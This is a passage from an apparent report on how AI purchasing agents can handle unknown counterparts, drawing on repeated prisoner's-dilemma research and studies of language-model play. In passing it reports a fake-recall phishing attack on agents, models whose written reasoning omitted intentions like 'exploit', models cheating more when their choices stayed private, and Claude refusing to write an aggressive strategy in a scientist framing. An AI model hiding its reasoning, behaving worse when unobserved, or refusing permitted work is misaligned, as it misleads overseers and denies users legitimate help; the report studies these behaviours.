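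Software agents also send signals that resemble the white flag. If a supplier's agent warns that a batch of brakes is defective, the buyer needs to read the warning quickly, even if it distrusts the supplier. A thief could exploit that by sending a false recall notice that asks the buyer to "confirm" its account details. The buyer should let anyone send a warning, but check it through the manufacturer's published contact details and never accept payment instructions through the warning channel. Marketplaces that host agents could help by removing any principal caught faking a safety warning, even if a first lie about prices leads only to a fine.

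## Reciprocity: answering conduct with conduct

Tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Russia did roughly the same when it expelled 23 British diplomats after Britain expelled 23 Russian diplomats. An agent can follow tit-for-tat without knowing whom the other agent serves or what it wants, so the strategy is an obvious candidate for dealing with strangers.

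### Axelrod's tournaments

In 1979 the American political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit computer programs that would play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. Each of the 14 entries played 200 rounds against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Under the usual scoring, both programs got 3 points in a round if they cooperated and 1 if they defected. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got 0. The program with the most points overall would win.

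Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, won with an average of 504 points a match. Two programs that always cooperated with each other would have earned 600 each. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 63 programs, which tit-for-tat also won. Entrants in the second tournament did not know how long the matches would last.

Tit-for-tat won the first tournament without outscoring a single opponent. It defects only after the other player has, so it can never finish a match ahead, but it never finishes more than 5 points behind. Another program outscored 12 of its opponents but came eleventh.

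Axelrod credited tit-for-tat's success to four properties. It is "nice", meaning that it never defects first, which avoids needless conflict. It retaliates, which makes repeated cheating unprofitable. It forgives as soon as the other player cooperates again. And it is clear enough for the other player to understand it and see that cooperating is the best reply. A purchasing agent with these properties would pay its first bill on time, withhold the next payment if the goods didn't arrive, pay normally once they did, and tell suppliers its policy.

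### How much the other entrants mattered

The eight nice programs took the top eight places in the first tournament, but their order was partly luck. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) point out in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* that it depended largely on two weaker entries, which Axelrod called "kingmakers". One of these, Downing, cooperated with tit-for-tat almost throughout, so tit-for-tat got 597 points from that match. Six of the other seven nice programs got between 158 and 309 points from their matches with Downing.

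Rapoport and colleagues then used the recorded scores to restage the contest, splitting the programs into three groups of five whose winners met in a final. Across all possible groupings, tit-for-tat won 11% of the time, while two other nice programs won 30% and 25%. Those two seem to have gained their advantage by defecting in the last two rounds, since everyone knew that round 200 was the last. Each beat tit-for-tat by 600 to 595, the result if both players cooperate for 198 rounds and one then defects twice. Still, nice programs won 99.7% of these contests, so the evidence for not defecting early is much stronger than the evidence for tit-for-tat in particular.

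Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code of all 63 entries running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the repeats. A program by Otto Borufsen, which had come third in the original, won 31%, so Axelrod could easily have ended up with a different winner. The programs cooperated 75% of the time, partly because many entrants had read about tit-for-tat's first win and had designed theirs to cooperate with it.

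Tit-for-tat dropped out of the top ten when Knight and colleagues reversed 1% of moves at random. When they instead added 209 newer strategies, it missed the top 16. Eleven of those 16 strategies had been trained by computer, and the leaders cooperated with each other while exploiting weaker players.

Borufsen's program did best of the original programs in the enlarged field. It mostly plays tit-for-tat, but it can break out of a run of mutual retaliation, and every 25 rounds it checks how often the other player has cooperated. If the opponent looks random or mostly hostile, it starts defecting. A purchasing agent could easily use both additions to tit-for-tat.

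### When to cooperate first

Suppose a share p of strangers play tit-for-tat and the rest always defect. The agent can't tell them apart in advance, and it has to choose between the same two strategies. If the probability of another round, w, is 0.9, a game lasts ten rounds on average, and the expected totals are as follows.

| | Against tit-for-tat | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays tit-for-tat | 3/(1 − w) = 30 | 0 + w/(1 − w) = 9 |
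| Agent always defects | 5 + w/(1 − w) = 14 | 1/(1 − w) = 10 |

Tit-for-tat therefore earns 30p + 9(1 − p), or 9 + 21p, and always defecting earns 14p + 10(1 − p), or 10 + 4p. Tit-for-tat earns more when 17p is greater than 1, meaning that more than one stranger in 17 reciprocates.

The break-even formula gives the same answer. Cooperating first costs the agent 1 if the stranger is a defector (9 instead of 10) and gains it 16 if the stranger reciprocates (30 instead of 14), and 1/(16 + 1) is 1/17. For any w above one half, the threshold is

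p > (1 − w) / (3w − 1).

At w = 0.6, tit-for-tat earns 7.5 against a reciprocator and 1.5 against a defector, while constant defection earns 6.5 and 2.5. Tit-for-tat therefore gains 1 point against a reciprocator and loses 1 against a defector, so half of the strangers must reciprocate for it to break even. At w = 0.5, the agent earns 6 against a tit-for-tat player whether it always cooperates or always defects. It then has no gain to offset the points it loses to defectors, so tit-for-tat never does better than constant defection.

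A better alternative to always defecting is to defect in the first round and watch what the stranger does. If the stranger defects, the player keeps defecting and gets 10. If the stranger cooperates, it must be playing tit-for-tat, so the player cooperates from then on and accepts one round of retaliation. At w = 0.9, that earns 5 + 0 + 24.3, or 29.3. Opening with tit-for-tat beats this strategy only if p exceeds 10/17, or about 59%.

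The trick works because tit-for-tat forgives quickly. Against a stranger that never cooperates again after one defection, the sly player gets at most 14 instead of the 30 it could have had. If everyone opened this way, players could also no longer tell from the first move who reciprocates.

The mix of players can change too. *The Good, the Bad and the Discriminator* (Brandt and Sigmund, 2005) models a population of players who use tit-for-tat, always defect or always cooperate. Successful strategies spread. Helping another player takes less from the helper than it gives the recipient. As long as there are no defectors, unconditional cooperators do as well as tit-for-tat players, so their share can drift upwards unnoticed.

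Suppose the benefit of cooperation is three times its cost, the chance of another round (w) is 0.9, and a few defectors enter a population of tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators. If more than 37% of the population plays tit-for-tat, the defectors die out immediately. If fewer than 1 in 18 do, the defectors take over. In between, they first multiply by exploiting the unconditional cooperators, then die out once they face mostly tit-for-tat players. Frequent attacks make such a population safer, because the share of tit-for-tat players has less time to drift too low between attacks. An agent that pays anybody who asks therefore endangers other companies as well as its own, because its payments help thieves keep operating.

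### What mistakes do

Suppose the purchasing agent and a supplier both play tit-for-tat, and a carrier loses a shipment. The purchasing agent treats the loss as a defection and retaliates in the next round, while the supplier, which has seen only cooperation, cooperates. The supplier retaliates in the round after that, and the two keep taking turns defecting.

Only another mistake can end this alternation. If a player cooperates when it meant to defect, both return to cooperation. If a player defects when it meant to cooperate, both defect every round until the next mistake. When the two kinds of mistake are equally likely, the pair spends a quarter of a long game cooperating, a quarter defecting and half alternating. Each player then averages (3 + 1 + 5 + 0)/4, or 2.25, per round, the same as if both chose their moves by tossing coins, instead of the 3 they would earn by always cooperating.

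Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that tit-for-tat deteriorates like this at any error rate above zero, and that a lower rate only delays the damage. If each player makes a mistake in 1% of rounds, the first mistake comes after about 50 rounds on average, so partners who deal with each other ten times may never run into the problem, but two programs that exchange thousands of messages a day soon would.

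The outcome is worse when mistakes go in only one direction. For example, carriers sometimes lose shipments but hardly ever deliver goods that nobody sent. Brandt and Sigmund show that two tit-for-tat players then eventually fall into permanent mutual defection, which leaves each with a payoff of 1 a round.

### Forgiving some defections

Generous tit-for-tat repairs such quarrels by forgiving some defections at random. How many it can afford to forgive depends on what a cheat stands to gain. A player who defects once against a cooperator gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. If the other player forgives with probability q, the cheat gets 0 instead of 3 in the next round with probability 1 − q, an expected loss of 3(1 − q). Cheating doesn't pay as long as

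3(1 − q) ≥ 2,

so the other player can forgive up to one defection in three. That holds when the game is sure to continue. At w = 0.9 the punishment may never come, and the limit falls to about 26%. The forgiveness should also be unpredictable, because a counterpart that knows which defections will go unpunished can save its cheating for those.

When two generous players each forgive a third of the time, a mistake leads to an average of two retaliations before one of them forgives. If mistakes are rare, the players earn close to 3 points a round.

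In simulations, generous strategies succeed only after a stricter one has eliminated the defectors. Grim (1996), in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma*, reproduced a result by the mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, using 121 strategies that all made occasional mistakes. Strategies close to always defecting spread first. By the 250th generation, a slightly imperfect tit-for-tat had eliminated them, but increasingly generous strategies then replaced it, ending with one that forgave 30% of defections. When Grim put the players on a grid where they met only their neighbours, the best strategy forgave two defections in three. The right amount of generosity thus depends on who meets whom, and unlike the players on the grid, an agent on the open internet has no fixed neighbours.

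Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after getting 3 or 5 and switches after getting 0 or 1. If one of two players using this strategy defects by mistake, it gets 5 and defects again, while its partner gets 0 and switches to defecting. Both then get 1, so they switch back to cooperating two rounds after the mistake.

Nowak and Sigmund reported the strategy's success in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993). They found that it also has the advantage of exploiting unconditional cooperators. Once it has defected against one by accident and received a payoff of 5, it keeps defecting. This is unkind to the cooperators, but it stops them from spreading and attracting defectors.

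Win-stay, lose-shift does poorly against players who never cooperate, because it keeps offering to cooperate with them. Against a constant defector, it gets 1 for defecting, switches to cooperating, gets 0, and switches back. The table compares average payoffs per round over a long game.

| Strategy | Two copies with rare mistakes | Against a constant defector | What the defector gets |
|---|---|---|---|
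| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (forgives a third) | about 3 | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | about 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Always cooperate | about 3 | 0 | 5 |

A constant defector can exploit generous tit-for-tat, but it earns less than the 3 a round it could get by cooperating, so it has a reason to start cooperating. It has no such reason against win-stay, lose-shift. Hauert and Stenull (2002), in *Simple Adaptive Strategy Wins the Prisoner's Dilemma*, found the same weakness when the reward for defecting against a cooperator was 4 instead of 5. In games averaging ten rounds, a constant defector earned 2.57 a round against win-stay, lose-shift, which earned 0.50.

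Win-stay, lose-shift also relies on both players moving at once. A company and its supplier usually take turns, with an order followed by a delivery and then a payment. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* calculates that, for players who take turns, two win-stay, lose-shift players score 106.5 points a game and two players using a more forgiving strategy score 174.8. The more forgiving strategy lost 36 points against a constant defector, which gained 148. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* reports that when players take turns, make mistakes and remember only the last round, every stable way of cooperating involves some random forgiveness.

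People become more forgiving when mistakes are possible, even without being told to. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 participants play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, and in most sessions a computer reversed one move in eight. In games with reversals where cooperation could in theory last, participants cooperated 63 to 77% of the time right after their partner's first defection, compared with 13 to 42% in similar games without reversals.

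Few players used tit-for-tat in the noisy games. The successful ones tended to forgive the first defection, and many retaliated only after two in a row. This leniency suits settings where defections are honest mistakes, but a hostile agent that worked out the rule could defect every other round and average a payoff of 4 per round. Where the gains from cooperation were too small to sustain it, Fudenberg and colleagues found that always defecting earned the most.

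### Strangers who rarely meet twice

Tit-for-tat is useless to a company that deals with each supplier once, because neither side gets a second round in which to respond to the first. Third parties can respond instead through indirect reciprocity, in which an agent that helps one party is later helped by someone else who has heard about it.

Nowak and Sigmund modelled indirect reciprocity in 1998 with "image scores". A player's score rises when it helps someone and falls when it refuses, and other players help only those whose scores are high enough. Hauert and Stenull note that experiments with people have confirmed the rule "help and you shall be helped".

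Reciprocity makes helping worthwhile only if players know each other's records often enough. Suppose that helping takes c from the helper and gives the recipient b, and that everyone helps except when they know the other player never does. Let k be the chance that a player knows the other's record. Someone who always helps gets b − c a round, and someone who never helps gets (1 − k)b. Helping is better when k is greater than c/b. If b is three times c, players must know each other's records more than a third of the time.

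Observers also need to know whom a player refused to help. If they know only that it refused, a player who turns away a known cheat loses image score just as if it had cheated an honest player, so anyone who cares about its score will avoid punishing cheats. If the purchasing agent hears that a supplier cancelled a customer's order, it should find out whether the customer had paid for the last one. Observers can also misread what they see. If they don't compare their judgments, they come to disagree about who deserves help, and a refusal that seems fair to one looks like cheating to another.

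In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992), the economist Michihiro Kandori asked how little information a community needs to sustain cooperation. In his most extreme case, players know only what has happened to them and can't recognise each other. Cooperation is still possible if anyone who suffers a defection defects against everyone from then on. Defection then spreads from victim to victim until it reaches whoever started it, so a patient player will not want to defect first.

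This works badly in large groups. The number of defecting players can at most double each round, so defection takes at least six rounds to reach everyone in a group of 64 and at least 20 in a group of a million. A thief will have left by then, leaving the honest players to suffer the collapse of cooperation, and a single mistake starts the same collapse.

Kandori's other solution gives each player a label showing whether it is in good standing. A player who cheats someone in good standing loses its own, and regains it only after its next few partners have punished it. Each player needs to see only its partner's label and its own, however large the community is. The public record in Friedman and Resnick's model works in much the same way. But someone has to update the labels honestly and attach them to names that players can't replace. On the Microsoft platform described earlier, a single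 false post turned dozens of agents against an innocent one.

### Where reciprocity fails

A player can retaliate only against someone it recognises, but hostile players can also use recognition to collude. According to *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2020), a group from Southampton University won a 2004 tournament marking the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's work through teamwork instead of reciprocity. The group entered many programs that recognised each other by their opening moves, and some then sacrificed their own scores to raise those of others. Sybil identities in a marketplace could similarly trade with each other at a loss to give one of them an excellent record.

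Reciprocity also requires the agent to survive the first betrayal. Tit-for-tat's guarantee of never finishing more than 5 points behind is valuable only because 5 points is a small loss in Axelrod's game. Rapoport and colleagues consider a game that pays each player 1 if both cooperate and −1 if both defect, but 200 to a lone defector and −200 to the player betrayed. One betrayal then cancels the gains from 200 rounds of cooperation, and they doubt that tit-for-tat would still win. In the earlier calculation, cooperating first risked losing 1 for a possible gain of 16. If it meant handing over account details worth 190, the threshold would rise from 1/17 to 190/206, or about 0.92. Retaliating afterwards wouldn't recover the money, though leaving, where possible, can prevent a second loss.

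Some hostile agents don't mind retaliation. The threat of mutual defection deters a counterpart that would rather cooperate, but a rival's agent that wants the company's production line to stop may be content if both sides refuse to trade.

The hardest case is a hostile agent that is willing to wait. Suppose that out of 100 new suppliers, 90 are honest, nine will cheat on the first order, and one will deliver faithfully until an order is large enough to steal. A good first delivery rules out the nine, so the odds that a supplier is honest rise from 9 to 1 to 90 to 1, a probability of 0.989. Later deliveries on small orders don't change those odds, because the patient thief makes them too. A probability of 0.989 is high enough for a deal with 10 to gain and 190 to lose, which needs 0.95, but not for one with 10 to gain and 2,000 to lose, which needs 0.995. A record of small deliveries, however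 long, therefore can't by itself justify the larger deal.

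## How language models behave in repeated games

Language models aren't programmed with an explicit rule like tit-for-tat, so researchers have to watch a model play to learn how it treats players who cooperate or cheat. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes early work by Akata and colleagues in which GPT-4 never cooperated again after its opponent defected once. It could also predict an opponent's alternating moves but did not act on the prediction.

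### Cooperation differs widely between models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports a much larger comparison, in which 25 models from seven developers played 38 games in 51,906 trials. In a typical trial, a model played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against one opponent, with the number of rounds known in advance. Before each move, the model was shown the full history, and it chose between neutral labels such as "J" and "F".

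In the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time when they play a single round. The models behaved much more alike in auctions and coordination games, so the uncooperative ones probably hadn't just misunderstood the rules.

The most and least cooperative models faced different sets of opponents. GPT-5 Nano played other models as well as fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, while Opus 4.6 played only the fixed strategies, once each per game. A model that reciprocates cooperates more when its opponents do, so a difference in opponents could fully explain a gap of ten points between two models. A gap of 70 points is harder to explain that way, especially since GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated with anyone.

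Successive small models from OpenAI and Google moved in opposite directions.

| OpenAI model | Cooperation | Google model | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% |

Cooperation also varied with model size. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time, and its larger models about 70%.

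A company that upgraded from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would see defections rise from about 50% of moves to about 94%. That is slightly less than double, not the 33-fold increase Affonso warns of. Cooperation would still fall to an eighth of its former level, a drop that a supplier would notice.

### The last round

In a ten-round game, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than 54% of the time through the ninth, but never in the tenth. Against tit-for-tat, the best possible plan is to cooperate for nine rounds and then defect, which earns 32 points instead of the 30 from cooperating throughout. People still cooperate 10 to 20% of the time in a round they know is the last, when nobody can punish a defection.

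Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated in almost every first round and in 56 to 57% of last rounds. Affonso suggests that these models may value cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that they may just not be reasoning backwards from the last round.

The decline from nearly 100% may have nothing to do with the end of the game. Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection. If 59% of its opponents cooperated in the ninth round, a model that kept reciprocating at these rates would cooperate in about 57% of tenth rounds. Reciprocation can't explain Gemini 3 Pro's sudden drop to zero.

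The purchasing agent can't tell from a counterpart's behaviour in earlier rounds which of these two kinds it is. It should therefore either not announce that an order will be its last, or pay for that order only after delivery.

### Reciprocating and forgiving

Affonso also measured how often each model cooperated immediately after its opponent had cooperated or defected.

| Model | After cooperation | After defection |
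|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.7% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more with opponents that had just cheated it, so a hostile agent would have every reason to cheat it again.

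Affonso calls the Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders" and likens them to a strategy that never cooperates again after one defection. The table can't establish this, because tit-for-tat also never cooperates immediately after a defection and would score 0% in the last column too. To identify a grudge, a researcher would need to see whether the model cooperates again after its opponent does.

In a game averaging ten rounds, a player can safely forgive about a quarter of defections. All the models that reciprocate forgive far fewer. If two agents forgave 4.5% of the time and otherwise played tit-for-tat, one lost shipment would lead to about 21 retaliations on average before either forgave. The models might forgive an isolated mistake more often, though, because their forgiveness rates include games against constant defectors, which a sensible player would not forgive.

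Mistakes did lower scores in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025), which had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write complete strategies for the game. The strategies Claude wrote from the standard prompt that were meant to be cooperative averaged 2.99 points a round against each other. When the researchers reversed 10% of moves at random, the average fell to 2.07. Two players who always tried to cooperate would still have averaged 2.89 with the same error rate, so most of the loss came from how the strategies reacted to the mistakes.

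### When the game may end at any time

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) tested whether models cooperate less as the chance of another round falls. They ran seven tournaments, most of which mixed two language models with ten classic strategies. The models were told the chance that the game would end after each round. Each tournament had five phases, and after each phase successful players gained copies and unsuccessful ones lost them.

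| Chance of ending after each round | Cooperation by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cooperation by GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

When each round has a 75% chance of being the last, the probability of another round is 0.25, well below the 0.5 that cooperation needs with these payoffs. Gemini adapted and grew from two of the 24 players to 16. GPT-4o mini cooperated more than ever and had died out by the third phase. In the tournament with a 10% chance of ending, GPT-4o mini's trusting play worked better, and it grew from two copies to three while Gemini stayed at two.

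The most successful player in that tournament, growing from two copies to seven, was an ordinary program that estimated which of four simple strategies its opponent was using and chose the best reply. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so small differences in the final numbers may be luck. The contrast at 75% is much too large to be luck, but it involves two small models that their makers have since replaced.

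### Working out who the opponent is

*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) reports that language models performed at least as well as the best of 240 classic strategies in a tournament. In another test, where the opponent changed strategy mid-game, the best model took an average of 3.7 rounds to adjust, compared with 5.4 for ten human participants.

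These results deserve little weight. Singh and colleagues don't name the models. They say in the abstract that the models adapted at least as fast as people, but in the introduction they say the models adapted worse. Some of the scores also look impossible. Against fixed strategies, the model reportedly cooperated 81.4% of the time and earned 4.25. If 4.25 is an average per round, it is too high, because cooperating earns at most 3 and defecting at most 5, which limits the average at that cooperation rate to 3.37.

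*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) gives better evidence about how a model judges its opponent. The researchers had a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model play 250 games against five fixed strategies. After each sentence of the model's reasoning, they asked it which strategy it was facing and what it would do, and recorded the probability it gave each answer.

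Reasoning helped the model exploit an opponent that always cooperated. The model rarely identified this strategy before reasoning but did so 88% of the time afterwards. The probability it gave to defecting, the most profitable move, rose from 0.27 to 0.83.

Reasoning made the model play worse against tit-for-tat. The probability of cooperating, which was the best move, fell from 0.71 before reasoning to 0.35 afterwards. In 94.6% of the rounds where the model's final identification of its opponent was wrong, it had identified the opponent correctly earlier.

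Part of the problem was that the model's own defections made a tit-for-tat player look exactly like one that always defects, because tit-for-tat answers each defection with another. The model saw only the last ten rounds, so after a long run of mutual defection it could not distinguish the two from that history.

The model could have cooperated once to test whether its opponent was playing tit-for-tat or always defecting. The game had a known 70% chance of continuing after each round. Cooperating once loses 1 point against a constant defector. Against tit-for-tat, it restores cooperation and raises the expected total from 3.3 points to 7, so the test is worthwhile if the chance of facing tit-for-tat is above about 21%. The purchasing agent could run the same test by placing one small order with a supplier after a dispute, if it can afford to lose the money.

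The model's written reasoning also did not show everything that influenced it. In 74% of rounds, the researchers detected words that never appeared in the text, such as "exploit", in the model's internal activity.

Some models choose a move without considering how it will affect later rounds. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models, three of which had extra training in reasoning. One of these, Qwen3-8B, often reasoned that if its opponent cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p and defecting earns 4p + 1, which is always more. This is correct for one round, but it treats p as fixed, whereas a reciprocating opponent will cooperate less after a defection.

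Qwen3-8B cooperated 53 percentage points more often with generous opponents than with extortionate ones, which are designed to extract more than their share. The difference rose to 80 points when the prompt included a reminder that the best move in a single round may not give the highest total. The same reminder did not help Llama 3.1 8B, which cooperated slightly more with the extortionate opponents than with the generous ones.

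### Strangers and long-term partners

The purchasing agent will deal with many strangers only once. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that eight recent models defected almost every time in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Only the older GPT-4o behaved differently. Two of the eight, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, cooperated about 40% and 57% of the time in Affonso's games, most of which lasted ten rounds. At least these two models seem to treat a single encounter differently from a longer relationship.

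Some models behaved differently when they received signals that the opponent was similar to them. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Gemma 4 switched sharply to full cooperation once the similarity was high enough. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when the similarity was 80%, and the model went back to defecting when the similarity was higher. GPT-5.4 mini defected throughout.

An agent has a reasonable argument for cooperating with an exact copy of itself. If both will make the same choice, they will get 3 points each by cooperating or 1 point each by defecting. But a thief's agent can claim to be a copy of the purchasing agent, and even if the claim is true, the thief may have given the copy different instructions.

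Smaller and older models often fail to distinguish strangers from regular partners. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared five of these models with people in 100-round games. People cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when their partners kept changing. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round of both versions. Gemma 7B cooperated 93% of the time with a fixed partner and 88% with changing partners, while Phi Mini cooperated more with changing partners (50%) than with a fixed one (28%).

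Gao and Raffo apparently ran each version only once per model, and they call for repeat runs. The models' only evidence that their opponents were changing was a statement in the prompt. Still, a company using a small model should not assume that telling it "you will never meet this supplier again" will make it careful.

Strangers may also come with a reputation. Jung and colleagues had models play single rounds against strangers whose recent moves gave them public scores from −5 to +5. The reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones, and the other two models 37 points more often. When their own choices would stay private, the reasoning models sometimes cheated strangers with a perfect +5 more than those with a +4, apparently because a spotless record can make an agent look like an easy target.

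The researchers also created anonymous societies, each with five copies of one model. In every episode, each pair played ten rounds. The agents could see how players had behaved in earlier episodes, but not which player had done what. In some societies, two of the five agents had instructions to keep cooperating and to forgive occasional defections.

With these two cooperators present, cooperation among the other three agents rose by about 9 percentage points for the reasoning models but fell by about 10 for the other models. Agents could not build personal reputations in these societies, so one that took advantage of the cooperators did not risk being recognised later. Adding some cooperative agents to an open marketplace therefore won't necessarily make the rest more cooperative.

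Games with more realistic conversations are harder for models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 contest in which 25 teams built agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. The agents haggled over fruit, chose a pub with friends, decided whether to join a strike, and negotiated an alliance between two villages threatened by raiders. In some scenes a contest agent played alone among strangers, and in others it played with copies of itself and a few strangers.

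The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline agent. Scenes that required persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. The weakest agents were particularly bad at discouraging antisocial behaviour, a skill an agent needs when a stranger starts taking advantage of it.

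All the agents ran on Gemma 2 9B, which was small even then, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. A more lasting lesson is that agents may work well with the partners their developers know but badly with new ones. Several teams' agents did much better in the practice scenes than in the final ones.

### What carries over to real encounters

In most of these experiments, the prompt states exactly what each outcome is worth, and the model chooses one of two moves. A purchasing agent reading a supplier's message has to work out for itself what it could gain or lose, and it has more options, such as asking a question, checking a claim or reducing the order. A model could reciprocate very well in the prisoner's dilemma and still fail to notice that a request for account details is dangerous.

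A model's behavior in one experiment can also be a poor guide to its behavior in another. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time in Affonso's games but 85.2% of the time in Payne and Alloui-Cros's 10% tournament. The two studies used different opponents, prompts and rules for ending the game, so it is hard to tell which of these caused the gap.

Even changes that should be irrelevant can affect how language models play. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) multiplied every payoff by 0.1 or 10, which doesn't change the best choices, and ran the games in English and Vietnamese. Both changes affected how much the models cooperated, and the language sometimes mattered as much as the choice of model. However, the paper's description calls one option defection while its payoff table makes that option the cooperative one, so it is unclear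 whether these changes raised or lowered cooperation.

Models may also recognise a famous game. In one version of their experiment, Willis and colleagues disguised the prisoner's dilemma as situations such as a negotiation over trade protocols and avoided the vocabulary of game theory. The models still wrote strategies that resembled those in the game theory literature. This would not make the results misleading if models did the same in similar business situations, as they might. But real situations are often less tidy, and a model that plays a textbook strategy in a test may not see that it applies to a late delivery.

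The story used to present a game can also affect how a model plays. When Willis and colleagues described scientists deciding whether to share findings with a colleague, Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy. The refusals stopped when the story was about commercial engineers in a similar situation instead.

A model with a high cooperation rate also won't necessarily be generous in other dealings. Affonso found that models that cooperated often in the prisoner's dilemma did not demand less when bargaining. There is some evidence, however, that cooperative tendencies carry over to other work. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) cites a study by Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, who report that models' "cooperative profiles" predict how well teams of them perform in scientific workflows. But an agent may not share a goal with strangers' agents, as it does with teammates.

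The figures soon go out of date as new versions are released. The most recent models in these experiments include GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The experiments don't include GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna, which Chu and Huang tested on whether to pay for checks. Cooperation changed so much between earlier versions that it would be unwise to guess how these newer models would play.

The company usually can't find out which model a stranger's agent runs on, and it can't see the agent's instructions. But it can test its own agent, and should do so again whenever it changes the model or the prompt. Useful test counterparts would include a supplier that makes one honest mistake, one that always cheats, and one that behaves well until it learns that an order is the last. The test should use ordinary business messages and the agent's real spending limits, and it should leave out any payoff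 table, which would reveal to the agent that it is playing a game.

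## Offers, promises and threats

In most of those games, players can show what they will do only by doing it. A supplier's agent can also say what it will do, for example that it will lower the price if the company orders more, or stop deliveries if the company doesn't. The purchasing agent then has to decide whether to believe the statement and whether to go along with it.

### Telling an offer from a threat

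Offers and threats both have the form "if you do this, I'll do that". The purchasing agent can tell them apart by checking whether refusing would leave the company worse off than if the other agent had never made contact. If it would, the proposal is a threat. "Order 500 parts and we'll take 10% off" is an offer, while "Order 500 parts or we'll post false reviews of your company" is a threat. A deadline doesn't turn an offer into a threat, because a company that misses it is no worse off than if it had never received the offer.

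People can disagree about what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a supplier has given the company a 10% discount for five years without a contract, and its agent now writes that the discount will end unless the company signs a two-year contract. The company believes the discount would have continued without the message, so it sees a threat. The supplier replies that it was about to end the discount anyway, which would make the message an offer to keep it. Even if they agreed on the facts, the supplier could argue that the message should be compared with what it owes the company, and that it doesn't owe the company any discount from the list price.

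The purchasing agent can avoid much of this dispute by asking whether the supplier would end the discount even if it knew the company would never sign. If so, perhaps because the discount loses money, the message is effectively a new price, and the agent should judge it like any other. If the supplier would end the discount only to pressure the company, a firm refusal may remove its reason for doing so.

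### What makes a promise believable

An agent has little reason to believe a stranger's promise unless the stranger would lose something by breaking it. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that companies benefit from the fact that they can be sued, because few people would lend to a company that could ignore its contracts. An agent whose principal is unknown can't offer the other party anyone to sue, so it needs another way to make its promises credible.

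An unknown supplier could put down a deposit that it loses if it breaks its word. If the company holds the deposit, the supplier has to trust the company not to keep it without cause. Escrow solves this by having a third party hold the money, then pay the supplier if the goods arrive or refund the company if they don't.

*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in trade between agents, describes an escrow system called the Agent Commerce Protocol. Two agents sign an agreement, and the payment and the finished work go into escrow. An "evaluator" agent then checks the work against the agreement, and its verdict determines who gets the money. In March 2026, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, ERC-8183, proposed a general version of this system. Its designers said they had seen over $3 million in trades between agents with no escrow or verification, although nobody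 has audited that figure.

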